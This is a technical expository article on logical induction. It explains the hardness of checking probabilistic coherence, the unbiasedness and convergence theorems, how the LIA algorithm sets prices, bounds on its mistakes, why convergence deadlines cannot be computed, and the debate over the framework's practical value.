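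Incoherent probabilities are easy to spot when they involve only two basic claims. But n basic claims can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, and the probabilities assigned are coherent if and only if some way of distributing probability over those combinations reproduces all of them. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a distribution exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

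NP-complete problems don't necessarily take fully exponential time. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which disproved the widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the algorithm's time bound is still not polynomial, so it does not put 3-SAT within a trader's reach.

Checking coherence remains NP-complete even if every sentence mentions at most two basic claims. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show this with a colouring puzzle. The puzzle has a network of points, some joined by lines, and the goal is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For each point, they assign probability 1/3 to each of "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". They assign probability 1 to the rules that no point has two colours and that joined points don't share one.

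If the puzzle has a solution, these probabilities are coherent, because they result from giving a weight of 1/3 to that solution and to each of the two others obtained by rotating its colours. Conversely, if the probabilities are coherent, the puzzle has a solution. Each point's three colours exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so every combination with positive weight gives each point exactly one colour. Every such combination also obeys the rules, so it solves the puzzle. A fast method for checking coherence would therefore be a fast method for solving the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

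In this problem, a short certificate can show that probabilities are coherent, because weights on at most m + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations are enough to reproduce m coherent probabilities. Incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, which is also short to write down, since it needs only one stake for each sentence and an amount of cash. But confirming that it wins in every case requires finding the combination in which it does worst. This means finding the combination that satisfies the sentences with the greatest total weight, which is also an NP-complete problem. So a trader may not be able to recognise a Dutch book even when given one.

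Coherence is easier to check in some cases. If each sentence mentions at most two basic claims and the links between claims form no loops, a program can do it in polynomial time.

### What hardness does not prove

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a logical inductor must stay incoherent. If no polynomial-time method exists for a problem, every fast program fails on some inputs, but those may not be the inputs that arise from a particular inductor's prices. For example, the colouring puzzle is hard in general but easy for any network without loops.

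The polynomial limit also applies only to the traders. LIA finds each day's prices by brute force, trying possible price tables one by one until it reaches one at which the combined traders can gain at most a tiny amount in any world. With that much time, a reasoner could also check all 2ⁿ combinations of truth values for the sentences it is pricing and make those prices coherent. In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017), Sam Eisenstat suggests making logical inductors respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly and give probability 1 to everything already proved. Because the deductive process can also take any amount of time, it could factor 2^q − 1 by day n and publish the ending. The kind of inductor Eisenstat suggests would then price all four endings correctly that day.

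The hardness results therefore limit what the trading criterion can force a reasoner to do. To show that a particular inductor stays incoherent, you would have to find a sequence of sentences that can be written quickly but that no fast program can sort into true and false, then show that the probabilities the inductor assigns to them remain wrong. Neither step follows from NP-completeness.

### Sequences that mix true and false claims

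"The smallest prime factor of 2^q − 1 ends in 7" is true for some values of q and false for others, so its price does not have to converge to 1 like the price of the sentences about the slow program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove weaker results about the average error of the prices for sequences that mix true and false sentences.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory either proves or refutes. Let tᵢ be 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. Now choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each day, so that the weights add up to infinity. A weight of 0 ignores that day, and a weight of 1 counts it in full. The weights must come from formulas that a fast program can write, but the formulas can use the prices up to that day as long as they vary continuously with them. The average bias up to day n is

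Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from day 1 to day n. The theorem, called Recurring Unbiasedness, states that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges at all, it converges to 0.

The theorem is useful because the weights can be chosen freely. They can count only the days on which q ends in 3, or only those on which the price is close to 80%. In the second case, if the proportion of true sentences converges, its limit must be close to 80%. A forecaster can fake this kind of calibration by giving 80% to some claims that are certainly true, to offset others that are true less than 80% of the time. But if a fast program can pick out the claims that are certainly true, another set of weights can count only those days and reveal the bias.

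A guarantee that holds "infinitely often" is still much weaker than one that holds "from some day on". To show why they couldn't promise more in general, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is a sensible price for every sentence. But each block contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share that have been true is at least about 90% at the end of a true block and at most about 10% at the end of a false one. A reasoner who sensibly answers 50% every day will therefore look badly biased most of the time.

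The bias does converge to 0 if the counted days are far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can work out the answer for one before the next arrives. In the factoring example, suppose the program settles old questions by trying every possible factor up to the square root. For 2^67 − 1, the question for day 19, this could take about 12 billion steps, so the next counted day would be roughly 12 billion days later. The average over the counted days has to become unbiased, but this guarantee doesn't cover the days in between.

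For sequences that look random, a stronger result applies to the individual prices. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p for every permitted choice of weights, so no permitted rule can pick out days on which the sentences are true more or less often than usual. By the theorem on Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, the price of φₙ on day n then converges to p. The idea of the proof is that if the price stayed well below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on just those days and profit on average, because the sentences would still be true with frequency p.

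If the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "the digit is 7" converges to 10 cents, which matches Good's answer about a remote digit. The price will be wrong for every digit, since each sentence is either true or false, but no available rule can improve on it. The weights may depend on the market's prices, which can reflect much longer calculations than a trader could do, so the digits have to look random even to someone who can see those prices.

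The endings of the smallest factors are not pseudorandom as a whole, because a trader can find small factors by trial division. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general version in which the frequency can vary from day to day and depend on the prices. Suppose 30% of the difficult cases end in 7, and no efficient rule helps predict which ones. The price of "it ends in 7" would then converge to 30 cents in those cases and to the correct value in the others. Nobody has proved that the endings behave like this, and a proof would also show that no polynomial-time method can factor these numbers.

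### Bets that never settle

In all these examples, the deductive process eventually determines who won the bet, but it may never do so for bets on conditional beliefs. The conditional price of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A, capped at $1. A trader can bet on B given A by buying one share of "A and B" and selling r shares of A, where r is the conditional price. If A turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If A is true, the trader gains 1 − r when B is true and loses r when B is false.

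Garrabrant uses such bets to construct an agent that keeps making an obvious mistake. The agent must pick either 5 or 10, and it scores that number divided by 10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its score conditional on each choice, then picks the number with the higher estimate. It ought to learn to pick 10, which scores 1 instead of 0.5, but Garrabrant shows that there is a logical inductor with which the agent converges to picking 5.

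The inductor resembles LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the score will be about 0.5 if the agent picks 5, and about 0 if it picks 10. The agent therefore picks 5, which makes the first bet accurate and the second void. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day. The other traders don't have enough money to move the prices much, and they can't make money by betting that 10 would score 1, because those bets are void too.

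This is consistent with the theorem about constraints, because the theorem concerns the difference between two prices, while a conditional price is their ratio. The constraint that "the agent picks 10" and "the agent picks 10 and scores 1" have the same truth value is easy to write down, so their prices on day n must converge to each other. But if the first sentence costs a tenth of a cent and the second costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, the difference is tiny and the conditional price is still only a tenth of a cent. When both prices converge to zero, their ratio can stay anywhere between 0 and 1.

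Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence as an extra axiom. This doesn't help the agent either, because if the theory refutes the sentence, the enlarged theory is inconsistent and the results about logical inductors no longer apply.

Eisenstat's modified inductor would solve this example. If it respects the connectives exactly and has already proved how the score depends on the choice, the two prices are equal and the conditional price is exactly $1. But Eisenstat points out that the interesting cases are those in which the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to learn them from experience. He also describes the wealthy trader as a kind of worst-case analysis, since the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is hard to predict. The example therefore shows only that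 the criterion permits the mistake, not that a typical inductor would make it.

A commenter on the post suggested giving money to traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not make the wealthy trader lose anything. Its bets on what would happen if the agent picked 10 can lose money only if the agent sometimes does pick 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

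The obvious remedy is to make the agent test its beliefs, and some later theories of rational agents require this. In Garrabrant's version, the agent picks any number whose price has fallen below a small threshold ε, and otherwise chooses as before. The false bets about 10 then lose money, and the agent learns to pick 10 except on a proportion of days that can be as small as ε. But the agent must deliberately take actions that seem bad, and a single one could be disastrous.

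Exploration can also mislead, because an action taken as a test may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Garrabrant changes the score to (the number picked + 100 × the price of "the agent picks 5") / 1,000. An agent that is expected to pick 5, and does, scores about 0.105 because the price is near 1, while one that is expected to pick 10, and does, scores only about 0.01. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the price is the same whichever number a test selects, and 10 always scores slightly higher in tests. The agent therefore learns to pick 10 almost every time and misses most of the available reward.

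## How long detection takes

The guarantees of logical induction hold from some day on, but the criterion does not specify that day. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues define learning in a timely manner to require that for every margin ε there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within ε of the right value, but they put no limit on how late N can be. Any more definite guarantee has to come from a particular inductor. The obvious candidate is LIA, because its construction limits how much money each trader can ever make, and therefore how often LIA can make certain mistakes.

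LIA consists of a list of traders and three programs. Budgeter caps a trader's losses, TradingFirm merges the traders into one, and MarketMaker sets prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

### How LIA sets its prices

No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so LIA lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, each of which defines a trader. On day n, LIA runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy, the trader follows it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. A program that needs n² + 5 steps never trades when paired with n², but it trades normally when paired with n³ + 5. Every trader on the list is therefore efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so LIA handles at most n traders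 on day n.

Some of these traders will bet recklessly. If one of them could lose without limit, the merged trader could too, and it would not count as exploiting the market even if another trader inside it were making unlimited gains. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. It calculates the trader's net worth in every plausible world, then shrinks the day's trade as needed so that the trader's total loss cannot exceed b in any of them. Suppose a trader with a $10 budget has already lost $7 in one plausible world. If the new trade would lose another $6 there, Budgeter halves it. Once a trader has lost its whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later trades. Budgeter runs before the day's prices are set, so it writes the reduction into the trader's formula as a function of the prices.

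A trader whose losses would never have reached its budget b trades exactly as before. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough that it never changes the trader's trades.

Published proofs affect the prices through Budgeter. For example, two traders each start with a budget of $1. One buys a share of φ for 60 cents, and the other sells one at the same price. The buyer then has 40 cents left in worlds where φ is false, and the seller has 60 cents left in worlds where φ is true. When a proof of φ appears, the worlds where φ is false stop being plausible. The buyer now has $1.40 in every remaining world and can place larger bets, while the seller still has only 60 cents. Proofs thus shift influence over the prices towards traders who anticipated them.

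The budget a trader needs is not known in advance, so TradingFirm includes trader k once for every whole-number budget b and multiplies that copy's trades by a weight of 2^(−k−b). For example, the copy of trader 1 with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/4, while the copy of trader 1 with $2 and the copy of trader 2 with $1 each have a weight of 1/8. The weights add up to 1. A copy with budget b can lose the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all k and b, so the firm can never lose more than $2.

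The list of budgets is infinite, but a trader can have lost only a bounded amount by any given day. Budgets above that bound leave the trader's orders unchanged, so TradingFirm can combine the copies of the trader with those budgets into one by adding their weights.

If any trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and the other traders can reduce the firm's worth by at most $2. Missing the first k − 1 days makes no difference, because the trades on those days could only have changed the trader's worth by a fixed amount.

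MarketMaker therefore trades only against the firm. It receives the firm's order for the day as formulas in which the day's prices are still unknown, and it has to choose prices at which the order gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that such prices exist. By this theorem, any continuous rule that moves the points of a solid cube around within the cube leaves at least one point where it is.

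Here each point of the cube is a table of prices for the sentences in the order. The rule takes each price, adds the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices is odd, as the paper acknowledges, but it works. If the rule leaves a table unchanged and the firm is buying φ, φ must already cost $1, because otherwise the rule would have raised its price. If the firm is selling φ, the price must be $0. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the order gains nothing in any world.

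With a single sentence, the market price is the one at which the traders' orders cancel out. Suppose one trader, with a weight of 1/4, orders 0.8 − p shares when the price is p, and another, with a weight of 1/8, orders 0.2 − p. Their weighted orders add up to 0.225 − 0.375p, which is zero when the price is 60 cents. This is the average of the prices the two traders favour, 80 cents and 20 cents, with the first counted twice as heavily.

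The fixed point theorem does not supply the table, and the exact solution may involve irrational numbers. MarketMaker therefore tries tables of fractions until it finds one at which the firm would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The search always ends, because the firm's gains vary continuously with prices and any table close enough to the exact solution will do. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on, so its total gain never reaches $1. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, so no efficiently computable trader can either, which makes LIA a logical inductor.

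### A limit on the number of mistakes

Garrabrant and colleagues need to show only that every trader's gains have some limit. They do not state its size as a theorem, but it follows from the numbers in their construction. The firm's net worth is always below $1, and the other traders can account for a loss of at most $2. So in every plausible world,

2^(−k−b) × (net worth of trader k with budget b) − 2 < 1,

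which means that trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

This becomes a limit on mistakes if some trader makes money from each one. The simplest mistake is pricing a sentence and its negation so that the prices do not add up to $1. Suppose a trader checks one sentence and its negation each day, taking the sentences from an efficiently computable sequence. If the prices add up to 90 cents or less, it buys one share of each. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains at least 10 cents straight away. If the prices add up to $1.10 or more, it sells one share of each and also gains at least 10 cents. To satisfy the continuity rule, it reduces its order steadily as the error falls from 10 cents to 5, and does not trade below that.

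This trader never loses money, so a budget of $1 is enough. More generally, if a trader gains at least e dollars on every day when the error is e or more, and never needs a budget above b, there are fewer than

3 × 2^(k+b) / e

such days from day k on. With a budget of $1 and an error of 10 cents, the limit depends on the trader's position on the list as follows.

| Position k | Limit on the number of bad days from day k on |
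|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 20 | 62,914,560 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10³¹ |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10³⁰² |

Even position 1,000 may be optimistic. If the list puts shorter programs first, a 50-bit program could have about 10¹⁵ others ahead of it, and the limit would have more than 300 trillion digits. However, the construction allows any order that a program can produce, as long as the list includes every efficiently computable trader. Someone who cared about one particular inconsistency could reduce the limit to 120 by putting the trader that detects it at the top of the list. But only a few traders can be near the top, so this would delay the guarantees for others.

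These numbers are upper limits. LIA may make far fewer mistakes, since many traders can profit from the same error and some will be better at it than this one.

### What the count leaves out

A limit on the number of days with errors does not determine when the last one occurs. If an error of 10 cents can occur on at most 119 days, one of those days could be day 30 and the next could be day 10¹⁰⁰. Someone looking at LIA's prices on a given day could not tell from this limit whether more errors were still to come.

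For a sentence and its negation, a bolder trader gives a date after which errors of 10 cents must stop. It follows the same rule as the cautious trader but trades 2ⁿ shares of each sentence on day n. It can write down an order that large quickly because 2ⁿ has only about n binary digits, and it still cannot lose money. An error of 10 cents on day n would earn it at least 2ⁿ/10 dollars, but its net worth has to stay below 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, where k is now this trader's position on the list. From day k + 6 on, a single error would break that limit, so LIA makes no more errors of this size in that sequence. If the bolder trader is number 1,000, the last possible error comes on day 1,005, whereas the cautious trader at the same position gave a limit of about 6 × 10³⁰² bad days.

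The bolder trader can place such enormous bets only because its profit is certain at once. For most of the inconsistencies that a logical inductor has to remove, the relation between the sentences isn't settled until a proof appears. For example, the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so a trader that buys "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" for 90 cents will eventually gain 10 cents. But until the proof arrives, there may be a plausible world in which the trader has lost the 90 cents. If it kept buying, its possible losses would soon reach its budget.

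In the proof that the prices of such sentences converge to 1, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a trader that never has more than one unsettled share in total. It must wait for the deductive process to settle a bet before it can use the money again. The wait may be a little longer because checking whether the published proofs settle a sentence can be slow. On day n the trader spends at most n steps on each check, and it treats a bet as open until a check succeeds.

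While the trader waits for a bet to settle, it cannot respond to new errors, so the limit on its winnings no longer limits the number of bad days. For instance, suppose the proof of the nth sentence appears on day 2ⁿ, and LIA prices each day's sentence at 90 cents or less. Even if the trader notices every proof immediately, the bet it makes on day 1 settles on day 2, and its next four bets settle on days 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. The last of these numbers has 19,729 digits. By day 65,536, the trader has made only four profits, although the price has been wrong every day.

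Reinvesting winnings greatly reduces the number of bets a trader needs, but the wait can still be extremely long. If a trader starts with $1 and always buys half as many shares as it has dollars, each settled bet increases its money by at least 5%. At position 20, it would reach the limit on its net worth after about 320 bets, compared with about 63 million for a trader that always bets one share. If every proof arrived within 100 days, 320 bets would account for about 32,000 bad days at most. But if the nth proof takes 2ⁿ days, the sixth bet settles on a day whose number has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

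A larger budget would let the trader keep more bets open at once, but every extra dollar halves the trader's weight in the firm. A trader that needs $100 to cover its open bets therefore has a limit on its winnings 2⁹⁹ times as high as one that needs $1. The construction ensures that the price of each day's sentence converges to 1 even when the proofs are extremely slow, but this limit is too high to give a useful estimate of how long that takes.

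### Why no program can compute the deadlines

Every theorem has a deadline, a day after which its price always stays above 90 cents, because the price converges to $1. A program that only prints that day's number gives the right answer for that theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no single program can give the right answer for every sentence.

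Suppose a program f takes any sentence φ and any margin ε and always returns a day number. If φ is a theorem, its price must stay above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). The program may overestimate the day by any amount, and it may return any number if φ is not a theorem. The proof shows that even this program would solve a problem that no program can solve, so it cannot exist.

Given a sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

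1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a whole number m and a day n later than f(φ, 1/m) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/m.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof. The second search cannot succeed, because f guarantees that the price stays above 1 − 1/m after the deadline.

If φ is not a theorem, the first search never ends. But a logical inductor's price for a sentence that the theory doesn't prove converges to a limit below 1. The argument is the same as for the trader that buys ever-cheaper shares of an unsettled sentence, except that here the trader buys shares of the negation. So for some m, the price stays below 1 − 1/m from some day on, and the second search finds one of those days.

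One of the two searches always succeeds, and it shows whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of such a theory, so f cannot exist.

No formula based on the length of a sentence can give a deadline either. If every theorem of L characters had a reliable price by day 2^(2^L), or by any other day that a program could calculate from L and the margin, that program would be an example of f. Any such formula must fail for infinitely many theorems, because if it failed for only finitely many, a program could store those exceptions and still decide all the other sentences.

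The result also covers learning in a timely manner, because a sequence may repeat the same theorem every day. The day N after which that sequence's prices are reliable is then a deadline for the theorem. So no program can return a suitable N for every efficiently computable sequence and every margin.

A better algorithm than LIA would have the same problem, because the proof uses only the facts that a program can compute the prices and that they converge to 1 for theorems but not for other sentences. Even if a reasoner gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 from then on, no program can compute its deadlines, which are the days when it finds the proofs.

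In LIA, too, the uncomputable part of the delay is the wait for a proof. Once the deductive process has published φ, buying it is risk-free, as is buying a sentence together with its negation. A trader can wait until it notices the proof and then buy 2ⁿ shares on day n, which forces the price close to $1 from that day or from shortly after day k, whichever is later. A program could therefore compute a deadline for any theorem by first searching for its proof. But it would return the deadline only after finding the proof, when a probability for the sentence is no longer useful, and it would search forever if the sentence were not a theorem.

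The impossibility applies to the prices of theorems, but not to every kind of inconsistency. In the modified inductor that Eisenstat suggested, which respects "not" exactly, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1 every day, so the deadline for removing that kind of inconsistency is day 1.

### Ruining the prices on any finite set of days

LIA's limit on mistakes depends on its list of traders and their weights. The logical induction criterion includes neither, and it gives no limit that holds for all logical inductors, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether the market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem Closure under Finite Perturbations.

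The proof uses a trader that exploits the first market to construct one that exploits the second. The original trader may not exploit the second market, even though the two markets differ on only a few days, because a trader can use old prices in its formulas. For example, it might buy a number of shares equal to the price of φ on day 1 every day afterwards, so changing that one price would change all its later trades.

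The new trader avoids this by using a fixed record of the first market's prices for the days on which the markets differ. LIA's price tables are finite, so when the first market is LIA, the trader's program can store them all. After the last changed day, the new trader places the same orders in the second market as the original placed in the first, at the same prices. Their net worths can therefore differ only by what they gained or lost on the early days, and that amount is bounded. If the original trader's losses are limited and its gains are not, the same is true of the new one. The same argument works in the other direction.

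If LIA were changed to set every price to zero for the first trillion days, it would still be a logical inductor. On each of those days, the prices of a sentence and its negation would add up to $0 instead of $1. A trader could make a trillion dollars from this error, but its profit would still be bounded, which the definition allows. The table's figure of 120 bad days for the first trader on the list applies to LIA but not to this altered version.

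Every logical inductor's prices must eventually converge, but for any date there is an inductor whose prices are worthless until then. The criterion alone therefore cannot establish that a price is reasonable by day 1,000 or any other fixed date. Critics and defenders of the theory disagree about how much this matters in practice.

The number of altered days must be finite. If LIA's prices were set to zero on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, a trader could buy "1 + 1 = 2" and gain a dollar on each of those days. Choosing the days at random would not prevent this, because traders can see the prices and could buy whenever that sentence was almost free.

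### How much work a day takes

A "day" in the theory is one step in a sequence, so these numbers of days don't translate into hours or years. If LIA completed one day's prices every 24 hours, 62,914,560 days would be about 172,000 years, but a step can take any amount of time, and later steps can take much longer than earlier ones.

*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the day is an arbitrary unit. An ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ), can be renumbered as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Even traders that use exponential time cannot exploit the new sequence. Each such trader corresponds to a polynomial-time trader on the original sequence that waits until day 2^(2ⁿ) to make the trades for new day n. By then, its polynomial time limit is large enough to run the same calculation.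 The new inductor seems much more capable per day only because each of its days includes far more computation.

The reverse does not hold. Even if no exponential-time trader can exploit the prices on the selected days, the prices on the days in between can be anything, so the full sequence may not converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries fractions. They chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than to make the algorithm fast.

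Even a small search takes a lot of computation. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ possible price tables, or about 10²⁰. To test one table, MarketMaker must consider all 1,024 ways of making the ten sentences true or false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the gain MarketMaker may allow the firm halves every day and is about a billionth of a dollar by day 30. New traders also keep joining, and each can bring more sentences.

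There may be no fast general method that could replace the search. Related work on forecasting suggests this, although it does not deal with LIA. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) studied a smoothed version of the requirement that forecasts made with probability p come true with frequency p. They proved that an efficient algorithm for meeting it to high accuracy would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in a class called PPAD. A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time program can turn it into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Most researchers believe that no such algorithms exist for the whole class.

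*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) distinguishes forecasting methods by how they choose each forecast. Some solve a minimax problem, which means finding the choice whose worst outcome is least bad, and polynomial-time programs can do this. Others look for a fixed point, and the kind of calibration they achieve is essentially in the complexity class PPAD. MarketMaker also looks for an approximate fixed point, so it resembles the harder kind. This hardness, like that of NP-complete problems, concerns the worst case, and a faster search might still work for many of the orders the firm actually places.

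Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. They leave its size as an open problem.

"Logical Induction" describes LIA's running time as "abysmal" and says that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". It compares LIA to Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out but whose basic idea, weighing the advice of many experts, is common in machine learning. LIA also cannot concentrate on a chosen question. A mathematician who wanted its probability for Goldbach's conjecture could not direct its computing time towards sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture, and would have to wait while it priced every other sentence that its traders had placed orders on.

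## The dispute over whether the guarantee matters in practice

Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and their critics agree that it is impractical. The two sides disagree about whether a guarantee without a useful deadline can help anyone build or understand a reasoner that has to give answers on time.

### What an impractical algorithm is for

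Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA with Solomonoff's theory, which describes a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations. The predictor gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. Practical methods already borrow from this approach, and Garrabrant and colleagues hope LIA will provide a similar one for questions of logic.

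The main difference is that each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the observations, whereas a trader only has to find a flaw in the combined prices. One trader might rely only on the fact that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price, and another on the fact that a certain program never outputs a number above 2. A market can combine many such facts into one set of probabilities, and a practical system might do the same without LIA's exhaustive search.

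Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest more direct uses. Game theorists and economists often assume that people know every logical consequence of what they know, and logical inductors could replace these idealised people in formal models. Engineers might also find it easier to build reliable AI systems that reason about programs or about themselves if they could relate the systems' shortcuts to an ideal algorithm that is known to behave well.

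The proposal about formal models works best for long-run behaviour. In a model of one decision on one day, the criterion permits any prices. An economist would therefore have to assume that the inductor had already learned the relevant patterns, and the model's conclusions would depend on that assumption.

### The objection that the criterion ignores speed

The most detailed criticism came in an online essay, which its author then defended in a long forum discussion. The critic accepted the theorems but objected to the definition of exploitation, which depends only on whether a trader's gains are unlimited and not on how quickly the market removes the opportunity. Someone who knows only that an algorithm is a logical inductor therefore knows nothing about its prices on any particular day.

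The critic illustrated this with two ways of finding the square root of 2. Newton's method starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the answer. The other method lists all fractions in an arbitrary order and tries one at each step. It also eventually gets as close as you like, but it could spend its first trillion steps on fractions above 1,000. The critic thought LIA was more like the second method because its list of traders is arbitrary.

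A researcher who had written a related paper on forecasting replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit. On this view, LIA is an existence proof that a single computable procedure can have all the properties in question, and faster procedures may later achieve them for a large natural class of problems. Machine learning offers a precedent, since a theorem guarantees that choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on past examples works for certain classes of hypotheses, including neural networks of a fixed size. Finding that hypothesis is NP-hard for neural networks, so engineers use gradient descent, which is faster and works well for reasons nobody fully understands.

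The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the learning theorem specifies how many examples are enough, while the logical induction criterion provides no comparable number. Suppose one of 1,000 hypotheses is always right. A hypothesis that is wrong at least 10% of the time fits n random examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. After 110 examples, the chance that any such hypothesis still fits them all is below 1%. Engineers also came to trust gradient descent because it worked on real problems, which the theorem alone could not have shown.

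Another participant in the discussion argued that a result about the limit is encouraging only when such results usually come with good performance in practice. If someone finds an algorithm that takes n¹² steps, a practical one may well follow. But if a problem has no polynomial-time solution, an exponential-time algorithm gives little reason to expect a fast one. This participant thought logical induction was roughly like the second case, except that the obstacle is computability rather than efficiency, because no program can compute its deadlines for detecting inconsistencies.

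Making each day's calculation faster would not necessarily help, because an improved LIA might finish each day quickly and still never reach the day when its prices become reliable. The participant compared this to a randomised program that gives the right answer slightly more than half the time. You can run it repeatedly and take a majority vote, but if its advantage over guessing is only 2⁻ⁿ, you need roughly 4ⁿ runs. For n = 100, that is about 10⁶⁰ runs, however fast each one is.

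This argument shows that convergence alone is poor evidence of good performance in practice. The guarantee of learning in a timely manner does not answer the argument, because that guarantee also starts to hold on an unknown day. But the argument gives no reason to prefer a rival theory whose computable probabilities have the same limiting behaviour, because there would be no computable bound on how long those probabilities take to converge either.

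### Two inductors that never agree

The criterion leaves a great deal open even in the long run. *the set of logical inductors is not convex* takes any logical inductor P over Peano arithmetic and constructs another, Q, whose price for a sentence φₙ on day n keeps differing from P's, however large n gets. Here φₙ is the self-referential sentence "P's price for φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". P's price for φₙ on day n converges to 50 cents. Q also admits traders with enough time to calculate P's prices and work out whether φₙ is true, so its price on day n converges to $1 for the true sentences and to $0 for the false ones.

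Both markets satisfy the criterion, since none of the traders, polynomial-time or slower, can exploit Q. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion may therefore know the answers to these questions or remain completely unsure of them, depending on how much computation its designer allows the traders and the market.

The average of the two markets, however, is not a logical inductor. Its price for φₙ approaches 75 cents if φₙ is true and 25 cents if it is false. A fast trader can buy when the price is near 75 cents, sell when it is near 25 cents, and make about 25 cents each time. The average has half of P's error on these sentences, but only P satisfies the criterion. The criterion penalises errors that a fast trader can correct, and here the trader can correct them using the averaged prices alone.

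### Counting mistakes and ordering the traders

The forecasting researcher also pointed to a stronger guarantee in the construction, a cap on what each trader can win, much like the limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars for LIA. Guarantees that limit the number of mistakes without limiting when the last one occurs are standard in online learning, the study of methods that make predictions one after another and learn from each result.

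The critic replied that the cap depends on an arbitrary list. If nonsensical strategies fill the early places, useful traders have almost no influence for an astronomically long time. The critic contrasted this with structural risk minimisation, which chooses among increasingly flexible classes of hypotheses. Its formula for the error includes the order of the classes from simple to complex, and a good order lets you find a suitable class with the data you have.

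The forecasting researcher thinks any such order reflects an expectation about which hypotheses are likely to be useful. Someone fitting a curve to data tries simple curves first because many real relationships are smooth. LIA's designer could likewise favour short programs by giving a trader written in L bits a weight of 2^(−L).

In LIA's construction, weighting programs by length instead of list position can greatly increase a program's influence. Suppose a 50-bit program detects some pattern and has 10¹⁵ programs ahead of it on the list. If each place on the list halves its weight, its influence is negligible. If its weight depends on its length, the cap for a budget of $1 is 3 × 2⁵¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ dollars. A trader that starts with $1 and gains 5% on each settled bet reaches that cap after about 750 bets.

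This is comparable to Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a 50-bit hypothesis predicts every observation correctly and with certainty. The predictor gives this hypothesis an initial weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of observations can never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰. That probability shrinks by at least a tenth each time the predictor gives the next observation a probability of 90% or less, so this can happen fewer than 330 times.

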